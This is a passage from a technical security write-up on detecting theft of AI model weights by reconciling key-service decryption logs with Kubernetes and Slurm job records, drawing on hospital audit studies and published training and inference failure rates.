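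The audit log offers a way to catch this, because Kubernetes now gives each token a unique identifier and logs it when issuing the token. *KEP-4193*, the design proposal for the change, describes an administrator who notices strange requests, takes the token's identifier from the log and looks up who requested the token. The requester is normally the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that runs on each host, so a request for an inference pod's token from a person's account would deserve attention. AWS's six tags don't include the token's identifier, so an investigator who starts from a Decrypt entry would have to search for every token issued for the pod.

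### When both records agree on a theft

Reconciliation is useful because a thief who requests a key doesn't automatically create a matching job. It stops being useful if the same account can both request keys and create jobs. Datadog Security Labs notes that with Pod Identity, any pod running under the linked service account receives the role. Anyone who can create such a pod can therefore, in practice, request the key.

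Suppose an intruder takes over an engineer's account and creates a pod under the chat model's service account at 03:05. Kubernetes places it on host B, and at 03:12 the pod requests the weight key. The scheduling and key-release records are both accurate, and they agree on the host, the time and the pod's identifier because the intruder caused both entries. A program that accepts any scheduled job would therefore raise no alarm.

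To judge whether the records are independent, a developer has to know who can write to the scheduler. On a typical cluster the list would include:

- researchers and engineers, who submit jobs and edit Deployments;
- administrators, who can also change settings and some existing records (by default, only the root account can read or write Slurm's accounting log file);
- the cluster's own controllers, which create pods, and the scheduler, which requeues failed jobs;
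- automated pipelines, which deploy new versions of a service.

Pipelines need particular care because they often have broad permissions. AWS's *How to manage EKS Pod Identities at scale* describes how to manage the links between pods and roles with Argo CD, a tool that automatically applies configuration files to a cluster. If the same pipeline also deploys the pods, anyone who can get a change into its configuration files can create a job and give it access to the key. If a developer lets AI agents launch research jobs, the agents should have their own accounts, because a job that an agent submitted under a researcher's name would look like the researcher's work.

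The comparison needs something that the intruder at 03:05 couldn't have created. The best candidate is an approval from an account that can neither launch jobs nor request keys. A developer can also store the key log and the scheduler's records in different accounts with different administrators. That makes it harder to alter both after a theft, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the intruder altered neither.

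A second person could approve each training run. For an inference service, somebody could approve each change to the service's software, service account and maximum number of copies. The reconciliation program should compare releases with these approved values, not the cluster's live settings. Otherwise, an intruder who found all 60 permitted copies running could raise the maximum to 61 and start one more without causing a mismatch.

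## How releases are matched to jobs

A program that compares the key log with the approved jobs needs an exact rule for deciding when a release belongs to a job. The rule must also limit how many releases can be matched to one job. Otherwise, someone could use a single approved job to justify any number of releases.

### The matching rule

A release consists of a key, a caller, a host and a time *t*. A job consists of:

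- the keys it may request
- the identity it runs under
- the hosts assigned to it
- the time *s* when it should load the model
- the number of releases *n* it should need

A release matches a job if it meets five conditions:

1. The job may request that key.
2. The caller is the job's identity.
3. The host is one of the job's hosts.
4. The time lies within the matching window, so *s* − *a* ≤ *t* ≤ *s* + *b*.
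5. The program has charged fewer than *n* releases to the job so far.

The margin *a* allows for small clock errors and for jobs that load early, and *b* allows for jobs that load slowly. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the host fetches the encrypted weights before the enclave requests the key, so a slow read delays the request. Reading two terabytes takes a little over three minutes at 10 gigabytes a second, but almost 17 minutes at 2 gigabytes a second. A developer would therefore have to set *s* and *b* from its own past loads, probably separately for each model.

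The hosts and the start time come from the scheduler. The permitted keys and *n* should come from the approval, not the live settings.

### What each condition catches

An approved job might, for example, load a small research model on host C at 02:30. A key release must meet five conditions to match that job, and each condition rules out a theft that would meet the other four.

An intruder who controls the job's program can request the flagship model's key instead of the research model's. The request comes from the right caller and host at the right time, and the job hasn't used its allowance yet, so it fails only the key condition. That condition works only if each model has its own master key or the encryption context names the model.

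The caller condition matters when several programs share host C. Another program there could request the research key at 02:31, and without this condition the check would attribute the release to the research job. The check is weaker against an intruder who can break out of a container. AWS describes pods on separate hosts as isolated at the compute layer, so giving sensitive jobs their own hosts would help.

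An intruder who copies the job's credentials to another machine meets the caller condition but not the host condition. This assumes the log shows where the request really came from, which a session name alone doesn't establish.

The time condition catches late use of a release allowance that the job left unused. Suppose the research job loads its model with a key that an earlier job left in memory, so it makes no request at 02:30. Its allowance of one release is still available that evening, when an intruder on host C requests the key under the job's identity. The intruder's request matches the job in every respect except the time.

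The count condition catches repeated releases of the same key. If a job requests its key at 02:31 and an intruder in the same program requests it again at 02:34, the two releases look alike. The check can reject one of them only because it is given the number of releases the job needs, in this case one.

For a job on many hosts, counting releases on each host is better than keeping one total. Suppose a training run on 64 hosts should need 64 releases, one for each host. If one host crashes before loading and an intruder on another requests the key a second time, the total is still 64. Counting by host reveals both the missing release and the extra one.

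### The procedure

1. **Collect both records.** The program fetches the key-service entries and the job records, and removes failed requests and duplicates. It should fetch jobs from slightly before and after the period it is checking, because a job due at 23:58 may not request its key until after midnight. It also has to sort the key log by event time, since CloudTrail's files are not in order, according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*.

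2. **Align the clocks.** The program converts all times to one time zone and corrects any known drift. A mistake here is usually easy to recognise. If a cluster's records are an hour off, nearly all its releases lose their jobs and nearly all its jobs lose their releases, always by the same hour.

3. **Resolve the identities.** The program uses the access key ID to trace each Decrypt entry to a pod. It may have to search several hours back for the matching AssumeRole entry, because a pod can receive its credentials long before it uses them. Mitiga considers tracing each event by hand unworkable at scale and automates the search.

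4. **Join the records on host and time.** For each release, the program lists the jobs whose hosts and matching windows fit, and then checks the key and the caller.

5. **Charge each release to one job.** If a release fits several jobs, the program picks one and reduces that job's remaining allowance.

6. **Hold unmatched entries.** The program waits for late records and tries again.

7. **Alert.** The program reports whatever still has no match, along with the nearest job and the conditions that failed.

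Joining records by host and time is common in performance monitoring. *LASSi* (2019) describes a tool on ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, that measured how heavily programs used the shared storage system. The storage statistics identified the machine that was reading and writing but not the program, so the tool combined them with job times from the scheduler's logs to attribute the activity to individual program launches. Newer versions of the storage software can supply some of this information directly. Similarly, a key log that included job numbers would make the join unnecessary.

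Standard data-processing software can do much of this step. Apache Flink, an open-source system for processing streams of events, has an "interval join" that pairs two records if they share an identifier and one falls within a set time of the other. The interval has a lower and an upper bound, and either can be negative. Setting the bounds to −*a* and +*b* around the expected loading time gives the fourth condition.

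The version in that documentation performs only inner joins, which keep matched pairs and drop all other records. This is a poor fit for reconciliation, because an investigator wants the unmatched records. Alibaba Cloud's *Interval join*, a guide to the company's hosted version of Flink, also describes a full join, which keeps unmatched records from both sides.

After a join, the program must still assign each release to one job. Suppose a service restarts on host A, producing two jobs that may each request the key once. Their windows are 02:00 to 02:13 and 02:08 to 02:21, and the log contains releases at 02:10 and 02:18. If the program assigns the 02:10 release to the later job, the 02:18 release has no job left and causes a false alarm. The program can avoid this by taking the releases in time order and assigning each to the eligible job whose window closes first. This works when the jobs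 have the same keys, identity and hosts. If these overlap only partly between jobs, the program needs a general matching algorithm that pairs as many releases with jobs as possible.

How long the program should hold an unmatched release depends on which record is late. It could be the job record or the AssumeRole entry that connects the caller to a pod. The AssumeRole entry comes through CloudTrail and can be delayed in the same way as the key-log entry for the release. A late key-log entry can't leave a release unmatched, because the program has no release to match until that entry arrives.

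Those delays have no firm limit. IsDown's *CloudTrail event delivery delays* (2022) reproduces an AWS status notice warning of delays of up to four hours in one large region. If a customer's storage is unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver the files for 30 days, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*. A developer can't wait a month to report every unmatched release, so it would make more sense to send a provisional alert after a few minutes and withdraw it automatically if the missing record arrives.

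### Two jobs and six releases

In this invented example, *a* is three minutes and *b* is ten. A chat job should load at 02:03, so its window runs from 02:00 to 02:13, and it may request the chat key once on host A. A research job should load at 02:30, so its window runs from 02:27 to 02:40, and it may request the research key once on each of hosts C and D. Every release of the chat key comes from the chat service's identity, and every release of the research key comes from the research job's.

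The program first checks the log at 03:30 and goes back to it later in the morning:

| Release | Host | Key | Result at 03:30 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:04 | A | Chat | Matches the chat job | Match |
| 02:09 | A | Chat | One more than the chat job needs | Alert |
| 02:31 | C | Research | Matches the research job | Match |
| 02:33 | D | Research | Not in the log yet | Match, after the entry arrives at 06:10 |
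| 02:36 | E | Research | Wrong host | Alert |
| 03:12 | B | Chat | No job | Alert |

The 02:09 release meets every condition except the one on the number of releases. The chat program may have crashed and loaded the model again, or somebody on host A may have requested the key for themselves. The checking program assigned the 02:04 release to the job because it came first. But an intruder could have made the first request and the real job the second, so the alert should show both releases.

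The release on host E is more misleading. At 03:30 the research job is missing a release on host D, and a release with the same key and identity appears on host E. An investigator might reasonably conclude that host D failed and host E replaced it. The delayed entry for host D, which arrives at 06:10, weakens that explanation because it shows that both machines obtained the key. Host E could still be a replacement if host D failed after 02:33, but the scheduler should have a record of it. If the investigator had closed the alert at 03:30, the delayed entry would have matched the research job and nobody would have looked at host E again.

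Without the host condition, the program would automatically have made the mistake of matching host E's release to the research job's second place and then reporting host D's legitimate release as the extra one.

The 03:12 release fits neither job. Its key and caller match the chat job's, but its host does not, and the chat job's window had closed an hour earlier. Autoscaling is one innocent explanation, so the investigator would need to check whether the service had added a copy on host B.

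### Jobs without a release

The program can also run the comparison in reverse and look for jobs that started without the expected releases. At 03:30 this check would report the research job on host D, even though the release had happened, because its log entry was late.

If no entry arrives, the cause may be a reused key, an unencrypted copy of the weights, S3 Bucket Keys or a filtered trail. The job may also have crashed before loading the model, so before reporting a problem, the program should check that the job began to run the model.

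These causes need not involve a thief, but all except the crash make one harder to detect. If jobs can load a model without a logged release, an intruder may be able to do the same. The developer can also use the reverse check to estimate the share of legitimate loads that the log misses. If the approved jobs on a cluster should have produced 1,000 releases last week and the log contains 940, about 6% of legitimate loads are missing from the log. The share for illegitimate loads could be very different, since an intruder may try to avoid logging.

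The reverse check won't reveal an intruder who deletes only their own log entry. No job corresponded to the 03:12 release, so deleting its entry would make the two records agree. Switching off logging for the whole cluster is riskier for the intruder, because every legitimate load during the outage would lack a logged release.

### The loading period or the whole job

A developer could skip estimating *s* and accept any release between a job's start and end. This is easier to set up and suits some kinds of data. LASSi could match against a job's whole run because a program may read and write files throughout, but a model load normally needs its key only at the beginning.

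For a chat service that runs for 30 days, accepting releases over its whole lifetime would make the matching window about 3,300 times as long as the 13 minutes in the example. The count condition limits the resulting risk, because if the service has already used its one release, a request on day 12 exceeds the allowed count under either method.

Under lifetime matching, a job that never used its release leaves a place open for the full 30 days. Suppose a service has 40 copies and three of them loaded the model with keys already in memory. An intruder on one of those three hosts could request the key at any time that month, and the request would match. With the narrow window, the unused places expire after 13 minutes. Lifetime matching also makes the reverse check almost useless for inference, because the program can't report a missing release until the job ends.

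Matching releases to a job's loading period takes more care than matching them to the whole job. A job that loads a second model halfway through, such as a training run that compares itself with an older version, needs a second expected loading time. A copy that restarts inside the same pod will also request its key outside the original window. A narrower window therefore tends to produce more false alarms, but a wider one gives a thief more time to request a key without being flagged. The loading period still seems the better choice for weight keys, and whole-job matching could be a fallback for jobs with unpredictable loading times.

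### Batches and streams

The program can run at intervals, such as every hour or every night, or it can process each record as it arrives. In a batch, both sets of records are fixed while the program compares them. RisingWave, which sells a database for streaming data, contrasts this with joining two streams that never end. The streaming program has to store earlier records until their matches arrive, and it needs a rule for events that arrive after their window has closed. It also has to use the right version of a record that changes. If a training run swaps host D for host E at 02:35, the program should compare a release at 02:33 with the old host list, even if the entry for that release arrives after the swap.

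A streaming program can report a match as soon as it has both records, but it needs a cutoff time to report that one is missing. Confluent, which offers a hosted version of Flink, describes a "window join" that gives no results until the window ends. Both records must also fall in the same window. With fixed hourly windows, this join would not match a job due at 01:58 with its release at 02:01, so the interval join is a better fit.

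The program can flag an unmatched release quickly. The scheduler assigns a job to a host before that host requests a key, so the job record should already exist when the release happens. If the program can read the scheduler's records directly, it could raise a provisional alert about host B soon after the log entry arrives, perhaps at 03:17. The batch at 03:30 would find the same release 18 minutes after it happened, and a nightly batch at midnight would find it almost 21 hours after. The reverse check takes longer in any case, because the program must wait for the whole loading window to pass and then allow for late log entries.

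A sensible design might use a stream for provisional alerts and a nightly batch to correct them. The batch could recheck the previous several days to catch most late entries, and it would also show whether the streaming program had stopped working.

### A test on hospital records

Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records. They often let many employees open a record and check the log for misuse afterwards, because refusing access in an emergency could harm the patient. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) tested a way to narrow the search by looking for a documented reason for each access. This seems to be the closest method to key-release reconciliation that researchers have tested on real data.

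Their data covered one week at the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. They also had tables of appointments, visits and documents such as doctors' notes, and later added laboratory tests, medication orders and radiology. An access counted as explained if a chain of entries in these tables connected the patient to the person who had opened the record. For example, Alice's appointment with Dr. Dave explains why he looked at her record. If her appointment was with somebody else, another entry would have to connect that person to Dr. Dave.

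About 97% of accesses concerned a patient with some event in the database or were repeat accesses by the same user. An appointment, visit or document involving the user, or an earlier access by that user to the same record, explained 90% of all accesses. Earlier accesses accounted for most of that 90%. Among first accesses, appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11%.

The main difficulty was that hospitals book appointments under a doctor's name, but nurses and other colleagues also open the record. Fabbri and LeFevre had no list of who worked together, so they inferred working groups from the first six days of the log by finding users who opened the same patients' records. On the seventh day, the simple reasons and these groups together explained over 94% of accesses. If that day was about average, up to 39,000 accesses still had no explanation. In a related test with automatically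 discovered reasons, the departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology and a nursing team that helps with intravenous lines across the hospital. These staff treat many patients without an appointment in their own name.

To see whether the method would also excuse improper accesses, Fabbri and LeFevre created a fake log of the same size by pairing users and patients at random. For first accesses, more than 90% of the accesses that the group-based reasons explained were real. When they added the laboratory, medication and radiology tables, that share fell from about 93% to 66% at the same level of grouping. Looser reasons explain more legitimate activity, but they also explain more improper activity. A developer that accepts any scheduled job as a reason for a key release faces the same trade-off.

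The fake accesses were also easy to spot. Only about 0.03% of all possible user-patient pairs occurred in the real log, so a random pair was unlikely to look legitimate. A real snooper may work in the same department as the patient's doctor, which would make the access look more legitimate. The study had no known cases of misuse to test against, so its 94% figure is the share of ordinary accesses the method explained and gives little indication of how many improper ones it would catch.

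*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018), a later study, examined a week of data from a large system with 8 million accesses that week. It concentrated on patterns that hospitals consider risky, such as opening the record of a relative or co-worker, and found that five simple reasons explained between 16% and 43% of these accesses. The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible, but they suggest that a high share for all accesses can hide a much lower one where the risk is greatest. In a summary published by Internet2, *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), the developer of a commercial successor claims that it filters out 95% to 99% of accesses.

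Hoang (2026), in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, tested simple rules on 500 simulated sessions, using warning signs such as access at odd hours by a different provider. The rules caught all 99 planted anomalies with roughly 17 false alarms. This test was much easier than a real log would be, because about one session in five was an anomaly. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* reports that tests on real audit logs are still rare.

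Denmark uses a form of the method nationally. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* (Nøhr, Parv and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Danish system looks for a hospital admission, a payment to a general practitioner or a referral to a specialist. If a doctor opens a record without any of these, the patient receives a letter. Auditors also check a random sample of the log twice a year and find a few cases of abuse annually, some serious enough to lead to a sentence. The paper doesn't give the share of accesses that the system can match to one of these events. The payment and referral records are useful evidence partly because they exist for other purposes, and a doctor who only wants to look at a patient's record has little reason to create a payment or referral.

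Releases of weight keys should be easier to reconcile than hospital accesses in some respects. A scheduler assigns a machine to every job it starts, whereas a nurse may help a patient without leaving any record except the access itself. The job can also be used to predict the host, the time to within minutes and the number of releases. The hospital method sets no expected number of accesses, so one appointment can explain any number of them. It also treats an earlier access as a reason for a later one. This would be dangerous for weight keys, because after one undetected theft from host B, every further release to host B would have an explanation.

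Hospital auditing also looks mostly for a different kind of offender: employees who are curious about a neighbour or a celebrity and don't invent appointments to cover themselves. A capable group trying to steal a frontier model might well create a job to cover the key release. Auditing a random sample twice a year may deter curious doctors, but a developer could lose an entire model through one unchecked release.

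## How autoscaling, failures and updates create key releases

Almost every key release on a working fleet is legitimate. A host needs the key when it loads a model, for example because a service is adding copies, a training run has restarted after a failure or a researcher is running a test. To spot an illegitimate release, a developer first needs to know how many legitimate releases to expect and which of them are likely to have no matching job.

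The expected total is a sum over causes. For each cause, the developer multiplies three numbers:

releases per day = events per day × hosts per event × key requests per host

A restart that happens twice a day on 60 hosts, with one request per host, adds 120.

### One copy on many hosts

The largest models are often spread over several hosts. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running a reconstruction of DeepSeek's serving system on 12 hosts with eight GPUs each. A host decrypts weights in its own memory, so starting one copy of a model on *g* hosts usually causes *g* key releases. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, hosts can't share a reply from the key service, because the service encrypts each one for the enclave that requested it.

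The number of key requests per host depends on how the weights are loaded and stored. *InstantInfer* (2026) tested starting up to eight copies of a small model on one host, and loaded the weights into the host's memory once rather than once per copy, so eight pods might need only one release. If Amazon S3 handles the decryption and Bucket Keys are off, S3 requests a key for each encrypted file it reads, so a model stored in 100 files could cause 100 releases on every host. A developer should measure the number of requests per host on its own system before deciding how many releases to allow per job.

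### Training runs restart all at once

The GPUs in a large training run normally work in lockstep. If one fails, the whole job stops, and every host reloads the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and other training state. If each host fails at a constant rate, doubling the number of hosts doubles both the number of failures per day and the key releases per failure, so daily releases quadruple.

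Several operators have published failure counts. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers two runs that each used 9,600 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers a South Korean run on 60 hosts and also cites Meta's count for Llama 3. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate for a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. The last column of this table is calculated from these figures, assuming eight GPUs per host and one key request per host at every restart.

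| Training run | Measured | Restarts a day | Releases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 7.8 | 16,000 |
| Later Meta run, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 9 | 37,000 |
| ByteDance, first run | 175 incidents in three months | 1.9 | 2,300 |
| ByteDance, second run | 125 incidents in one month | 4.2 | 5,000 |
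| Lablup, 60 hosts | 224 sessions in 73 days | 3.1 | 180 |

The Lablup figure is probably too high because many sessions failed early and may never have requested a key. Only 13 of the 104 sessions that staff started by hand reached training.

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or 80 a day. If all 12,500 hosts requested the key after each failure, one job would cause a million releases a day. A restart at that size takes up to ten minutes, so thousands of releases would arrive within minutes of each other. The failure rate is plausible, because *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for network links alone that a cluster with 100,000 GPUs would see its first failure in under half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

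Engineers also restart training on purpose. Wan and colleagues recorded about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs in three months, and 9,582 of them were manual restarts to change code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs had 28 runs in ten days, partly because engineers kept adjusting it.

These totals are upper limits, because developers are trying to avoid full reloads. Meta's new system restarts only the affected section, which may contain thousands of GPUs, while the rest of the job continues. The restarted machines copy the current weights from other GPUs, which may not require a key release. ByteDance keeps recent checkpoints in its hosts' memory and on their local disks. A host may need a key to open these checkpoints, depending on how the developer protects them. Restarts that look the same in the scheduler could therefore cause anywhere from zero releases to one per host.

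Saving a model may cause more releases than loading it. Lablup detected 523 checkpoints in 55 days. If each of the 60 hosts requested a new data key for its part of every checkpoint, that would add about 570 releases a day, three times as many as the restarts cause. A developer can reduce the number of releases by using one data key for several checkpoints, although a leaked key would then expose more of them.

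### Inference fleets change all day

Demand for a chat service usually rises during the day and falls at night. DeepSeek's account of its inference system, reposted as *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), gives figures for one 24-hour period in February 2025. The service used 278 hosts at its peak and 226.75 on average, and DeepSeek used the spare hosts for research and training at night. The lowest number can't have been above the average, so the peak and the low differed by at least 52 hosts. Each host that changes over may cause two releases per cycle, one for the night job's model and one when it returns to the chat service. (DeepSeek publishes its weights, so its figures are useful here only as evidence of how hosts move.)

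Autoscaling can trigger many key releases in a short time. *Taming the Chaos* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes an autoscaler that ByteDance runs on tens of thousands of GPUs. For one chat service, it cut GPU use by 41.3%. The autoscaler waits between changes so that it doesn't keep adding and removing the same machines, which should also prevent some unnecessary releases. Under one of its policies, it adds 20% more copies in a single step when a service slows down seriously. A service with 500 copies, each on one host, would then produce 100 releases in quick succession.

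Failures cause fewer key releases in inference than in training because each inference failure affects a single copy of the model. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks, or about 46 a day, on an NVIDIA cluster with 918 GPUs and about 150 copies of various models. Each copy restarted about once every three days on average, and each restart typically involved one host.

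At least 77% of these failures left the GPU and its memory intact. NVIDIA has since built a service that keeps the weights in GPU memory when the program using them crashes, so a replacement program can use them without reloading. If a developer adopted it, many of the restarts would no longer produce key releases. Scaling up can also happen without key releases. In *λScale* (2025), new machines receive a model from other machines over a fast network, and if the weights travel unencrypted between protected machines, the new ones don't need the key.

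When a model is updated, every host that serves it must load the new weights, usually one batch of hosts at a time. Maintenance also makes hosts reload weights, even when the model hasn't changed. *LUMEN* (2026) counts planned reboots among the events that stop every model-serving program on a host, and assumes that each such event requires a full reload. In the Meta run on 32,000 GPUs, maintenance and system reboots accounted for 80 of the 678 listed interruptions. Operators also move copies of a model between hosts to avoid faults or even out the load, which *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) recommends automating. Moving an entire copy that uses *g* hosts causes another *g* releases.

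Occasionally, maintenance affects much of a fleet at once. In June 2025, a routine operating-system update disconnected a significant number of OpenAI's GPU hosts from the network. OpenAI restored service partly by reinstalling the hosts' software (re-imaging). Any host that had been serving a model would have had to load it again at an unplanned time.

### Research jobs and reclaimed machines

Evaluation and debugging runs are numerous and irregular. The number of jobs can also vary widely between clusters at the same organisation. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analysed records from two clusters used only for developing language models, one with 664,000 GPU jobs and the other with 20,000.

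Slurm has no field for the model, so its records may show little about what these jobs loaded. *OmniPilot* (2026) searched 500,000 jobs in a Slurm database for ones serving a language model and could identify only 903. Even if a job was running on the right host when the research key was released, the investigator might not be able to confirm that the job needed that key.

Many research jobs also run on low-priority machines, which the operator can reclaim for more important work. *GFS* (2025) found high eviction rates during peak demand on a production cluster with 10,365 GPUs. An evicted job that restarts elsewhere may load its model two or more times, even though the researcher submitted it only once.

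### Thirty thousand releases a day

A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 hosts that each load weights three times a day, with one key request per load, would produce 30,000 releases a day. Three loads a day is a middling rate among the published figures. The training runs above restarted between about two and nine times a day, while an NVIDIA inference copy restarted about once every three days.

The total could break down like this, with 3,000 hosts in one training run, 6,000 serving users and 1,000 for research:

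| Cause | Calculation | Releases a day | Basis for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training restarts | 3,000 hosts × 4 | 12,000 | Similar to ByteDance's second run |
| Autoscaling | 2,400 hosts × 2 | 4,800 | Similar to the saving in ByteDance's chat service |
| Inference restarts | 6,000 hosts × 0.3 | 1,800 | NVIDIA's restart rate |
| New model versions | 6,000 hosts × 0.5 | 3,000 | Invented: one update every two days |
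| Evaluation and debugging | 1,000 hosts × 8 | 8,000 | Invented |
| Moves and reclaimed machines | 400 hosts × 1 | 400 | Invented |
| **Total** | | **30,000** | |

The average is about 21 releases a minute, but the rate would vary widely. A training restart could add 3,000 releases in ten minutes, or 300 a minute, and then that part of the fleet might be quiet for hours. A sudden jump in volume is therefore poor evidence of theft on this fleet, and an intruder's single release would not noticeably change the total.

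### What each cause looks like in the records

| Cause | Mainly affects | Key log | Job record | Common reason for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscaling | Inference | Releases on hosts new to the service | New pods under an old Deployment | The host list is out of date |
| Restart after a failure | Both | The same key again, on every host in training or one copy's hosts in inference | A new run in Slurm, or the same pod with a higher restart count in Kubernetes | The job has used its allowed releases |
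| New model version | Inference | A new key, spreading across the service | A changed Deployment and new pods | The approval still lists the old model |
| Move or maintenance | Both | The same key from a different host | One pod ends and another starts | The check uses the old host |
| Reclaimed machine | Research | Two or more releases on different hosts | An eviction, then a requeued job | The search returns only the latest run |
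| Evaluation or debugging | Research | Isolated, often repeated releases | Many short jobs | The record doesn't identify the model |

Most of these releases will match if the job record is complete and up to date. Some of the rest fail to match because the developer recorded the explanation badly or the program looked in the wrong place, and others because nobody recorded an explanation.

### Mismatches that a better record would explain

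A developer might list its running pods every few minutes instead of collecting every change. If a pod starts, requests the key and disappears between two lists, its key release won't match any recorded job. Restarts are also easy to miss because a crashed program often restarts inside the same pod. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues had to detect these restarts from a counter, and they recorded one interruption even if the counter had risen by several since the previous sample. That was reasonable for measuring downtime, but a developer checking key releases against the same data would expect one release and might find four.

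They also couldn't use their monitoring data to link 506 of the 5,762 restarts, almost 9%, to a host. A developer could avoid this by saving each pod's Kubernetes record before it disappears.

In training, the scheduler's log may lack the reason for a second key release. *MoFa* (2025) distinguishes failures that the Kubernetes scheduler detects from crashes of the training program, which the training framework detects. If the framework restarts the program without creating a new pod, the reason for the second release will be in the framework's log.

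A retry storm happens when many programs repeatedly try to recover at the same time. In the NVIDIA cluster, some badly configured services restarted more than 100 times in a day without serving a user. One of Lablup's training jobs failed 30 times in a row, about 11 minutes apart. If all 60 hosts had requested the key at each attempt, the job would have triggered 1,800 key releases in five and a half hours.

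Repeated attempts can make the original fault worse. Google's report on a June 2025 outage, reproduced by the software company Ventrata, describes a "herd effect" in which restarting tasks overloaded a database they all needed. Google's software lacked randomised delays between attempts. If thousands of hosts overloaded a key service in the same way, some might time out and send another request after the service had already granted the first. The log would then contain two releases for a single load. A loader could record a retry number to explain the second release, but an intruder controlling the loader could write a false number.

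**Late loading.** A pod's creation time can be a poor guide to when it will request the key. *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (2026) reports that a new model-serving pod takes two to ten minutes to start. Some systems deliberately create pods before loading the weights. *DeepServe* (2025) prepares pods in advance and loads the weights only when demand rises, so an idle pod created at 09:00 might not request the key until 14:00. The loading program would therefore need to record when it was told to load.

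Delays in a cloud service can also delay the whole sequence. During a May 2025 incident, Google Cloud (2025) reported that typical delays for virtual-machine operations had risen from seconds to minutes, and the slowest from minutes to hours. A window that starts at the planned time would miss the delayed key releases, but one that starts when the machine becomes ready would include most of them.

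**Clock differences.** Two systems with accurate clocks can still record different times for the same event, because they may detect it at different moments. In a sample of restarts on the NVIDIA cluster, the start time in Kubernetes was typically 15 seconds earlier than in the monitoring data, and the gap was under 32 seconds in 90% of cases. The matching window's margin for clock errors would cover this gap, and the program should already have corrected any larger drift when it aligned the clocks.

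**Reused host names.** After a repair, an operator may give a replacement machine the old machine's name. The scheduler's records then show the same name as before, while the key log contains a new instance ID. A program with an old table of names and IDs will report the release as coming from an unknown host. Worse, it could attribute an old machine's release to the new one. The developer needs to keep a record of when each machine had each name, not just the current list.

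Autoscaling can make an inventory, the list of machines assigned to each job or service, outdated within minutes. For example, ByteDance's autoscaler stops sending users to a copy of a model before shutting it down, and puts the copy back into use if the service slows down. An inventory based on which copies accept users would omit this one while it was still running. If the copy then crashed and reloaded, its key release would appear to come from a host with no job.

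Training has a smaller version of this problem. Wan and colleagues keep standby machines ready to replace faulty ones, including four for a job on 1,024 machines. When a standby joins the job, it may request the key before the job's host list changes. The program could account for this release by checking that the machine is on a separate list of approved standbys and that one of the original hosts has left.

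### Mismatches that no record explains

During an outage, an engineer may log in to a host and start a model by hand. This bypasses the scheduler, so the only evidence of a legitimate purpose might be a chat message or the engineer's memory. The key release would look much like the one on host B at 03:12. A ticket written afterwards is weaker evidence than an approval made beforehand, because an intruder using the engineer's account could write the same ticket.

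An outage can also interrupt the job record. In December 2024, a new monitoring system overloaded OpenAI's Kubernetes clusters. Willison's *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* quotes the company's account that the control plane failed in most of its large clusters. The control plane assigns pods to hosts and stores their records. A host can generally restart a crashed program without the control plane, and that program could still request a weight key from a separate key service. The host may report the restart later, but that information could be lost if the host fails first.

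A crash can also destroy evidence if a host requests the key and then loses power before sending its logs anywhere. The job record could confirm that the host was meant to load the model, but if the host made two requests, it may be impossible to tell whether the second was a retry.

Tuning the matching rule won't resolve these cases, because the missing evidence was lost or never recorded. A developer can make them rarer by requiring engineers to register emergency runs before starting them and by sending the loader's logs off the host immediately. The developer will still have to investigate some releases by asking people what they were doing.

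### Fixed training runs and elastic fleets

A fixed training run is easier to check because its releases follow a predictable pattern. Lablup's cluster had 63 hosts, and the training job needed 60 of them, so nearly the same machines took part each time. If each host requests the key once, a restart should produce 60 releases close together. A release to a 61st host, or one that comes three hours after the others, is easy to notice. The job's log should also record the stop and restart.

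Key releases in an elastic inference fleet follow no regular pattern, because copies of the model start and stop throughout the day and a crash can cause a release at any time on any host in the service. When the scheduler adds a copy, it may use a host that was running a research job an hour earlier. The only evidence that the new copy belongs there may be a record that the cluster created minutes earlier.

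This advantage shrinks as training becomes more elastic. In Meta's newer system, parts of a job restart while the rest keep training, so the key releases from a single run would be spread out over time, more like those of an inference service.

Even on a fixed cluster, a scheduled job may not involve loading a model. Lablup found that operators kept unreliable hosts out of the main training run by assigning small single-host sessions to them. Such a session may exist only to occupy the machine, which is another reason not to match a key release to a job just because both occurred on the same host.

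## Anomaly alerts on key services in cloud security tools

To match releases to jobs, a developer has to collect job records and keep them up to date. Cloud providers and security companies sell monitoring tools that don't need them. These tools read a cloud account's request log and raise an alert when a request looks unusual. Some cover key services, so a developer might hope to use them instead of reconciliation.

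### How a tool learns what is usual

The tool first builds a baseline of what each caller normally does, then flags new requests that differ enough from it.

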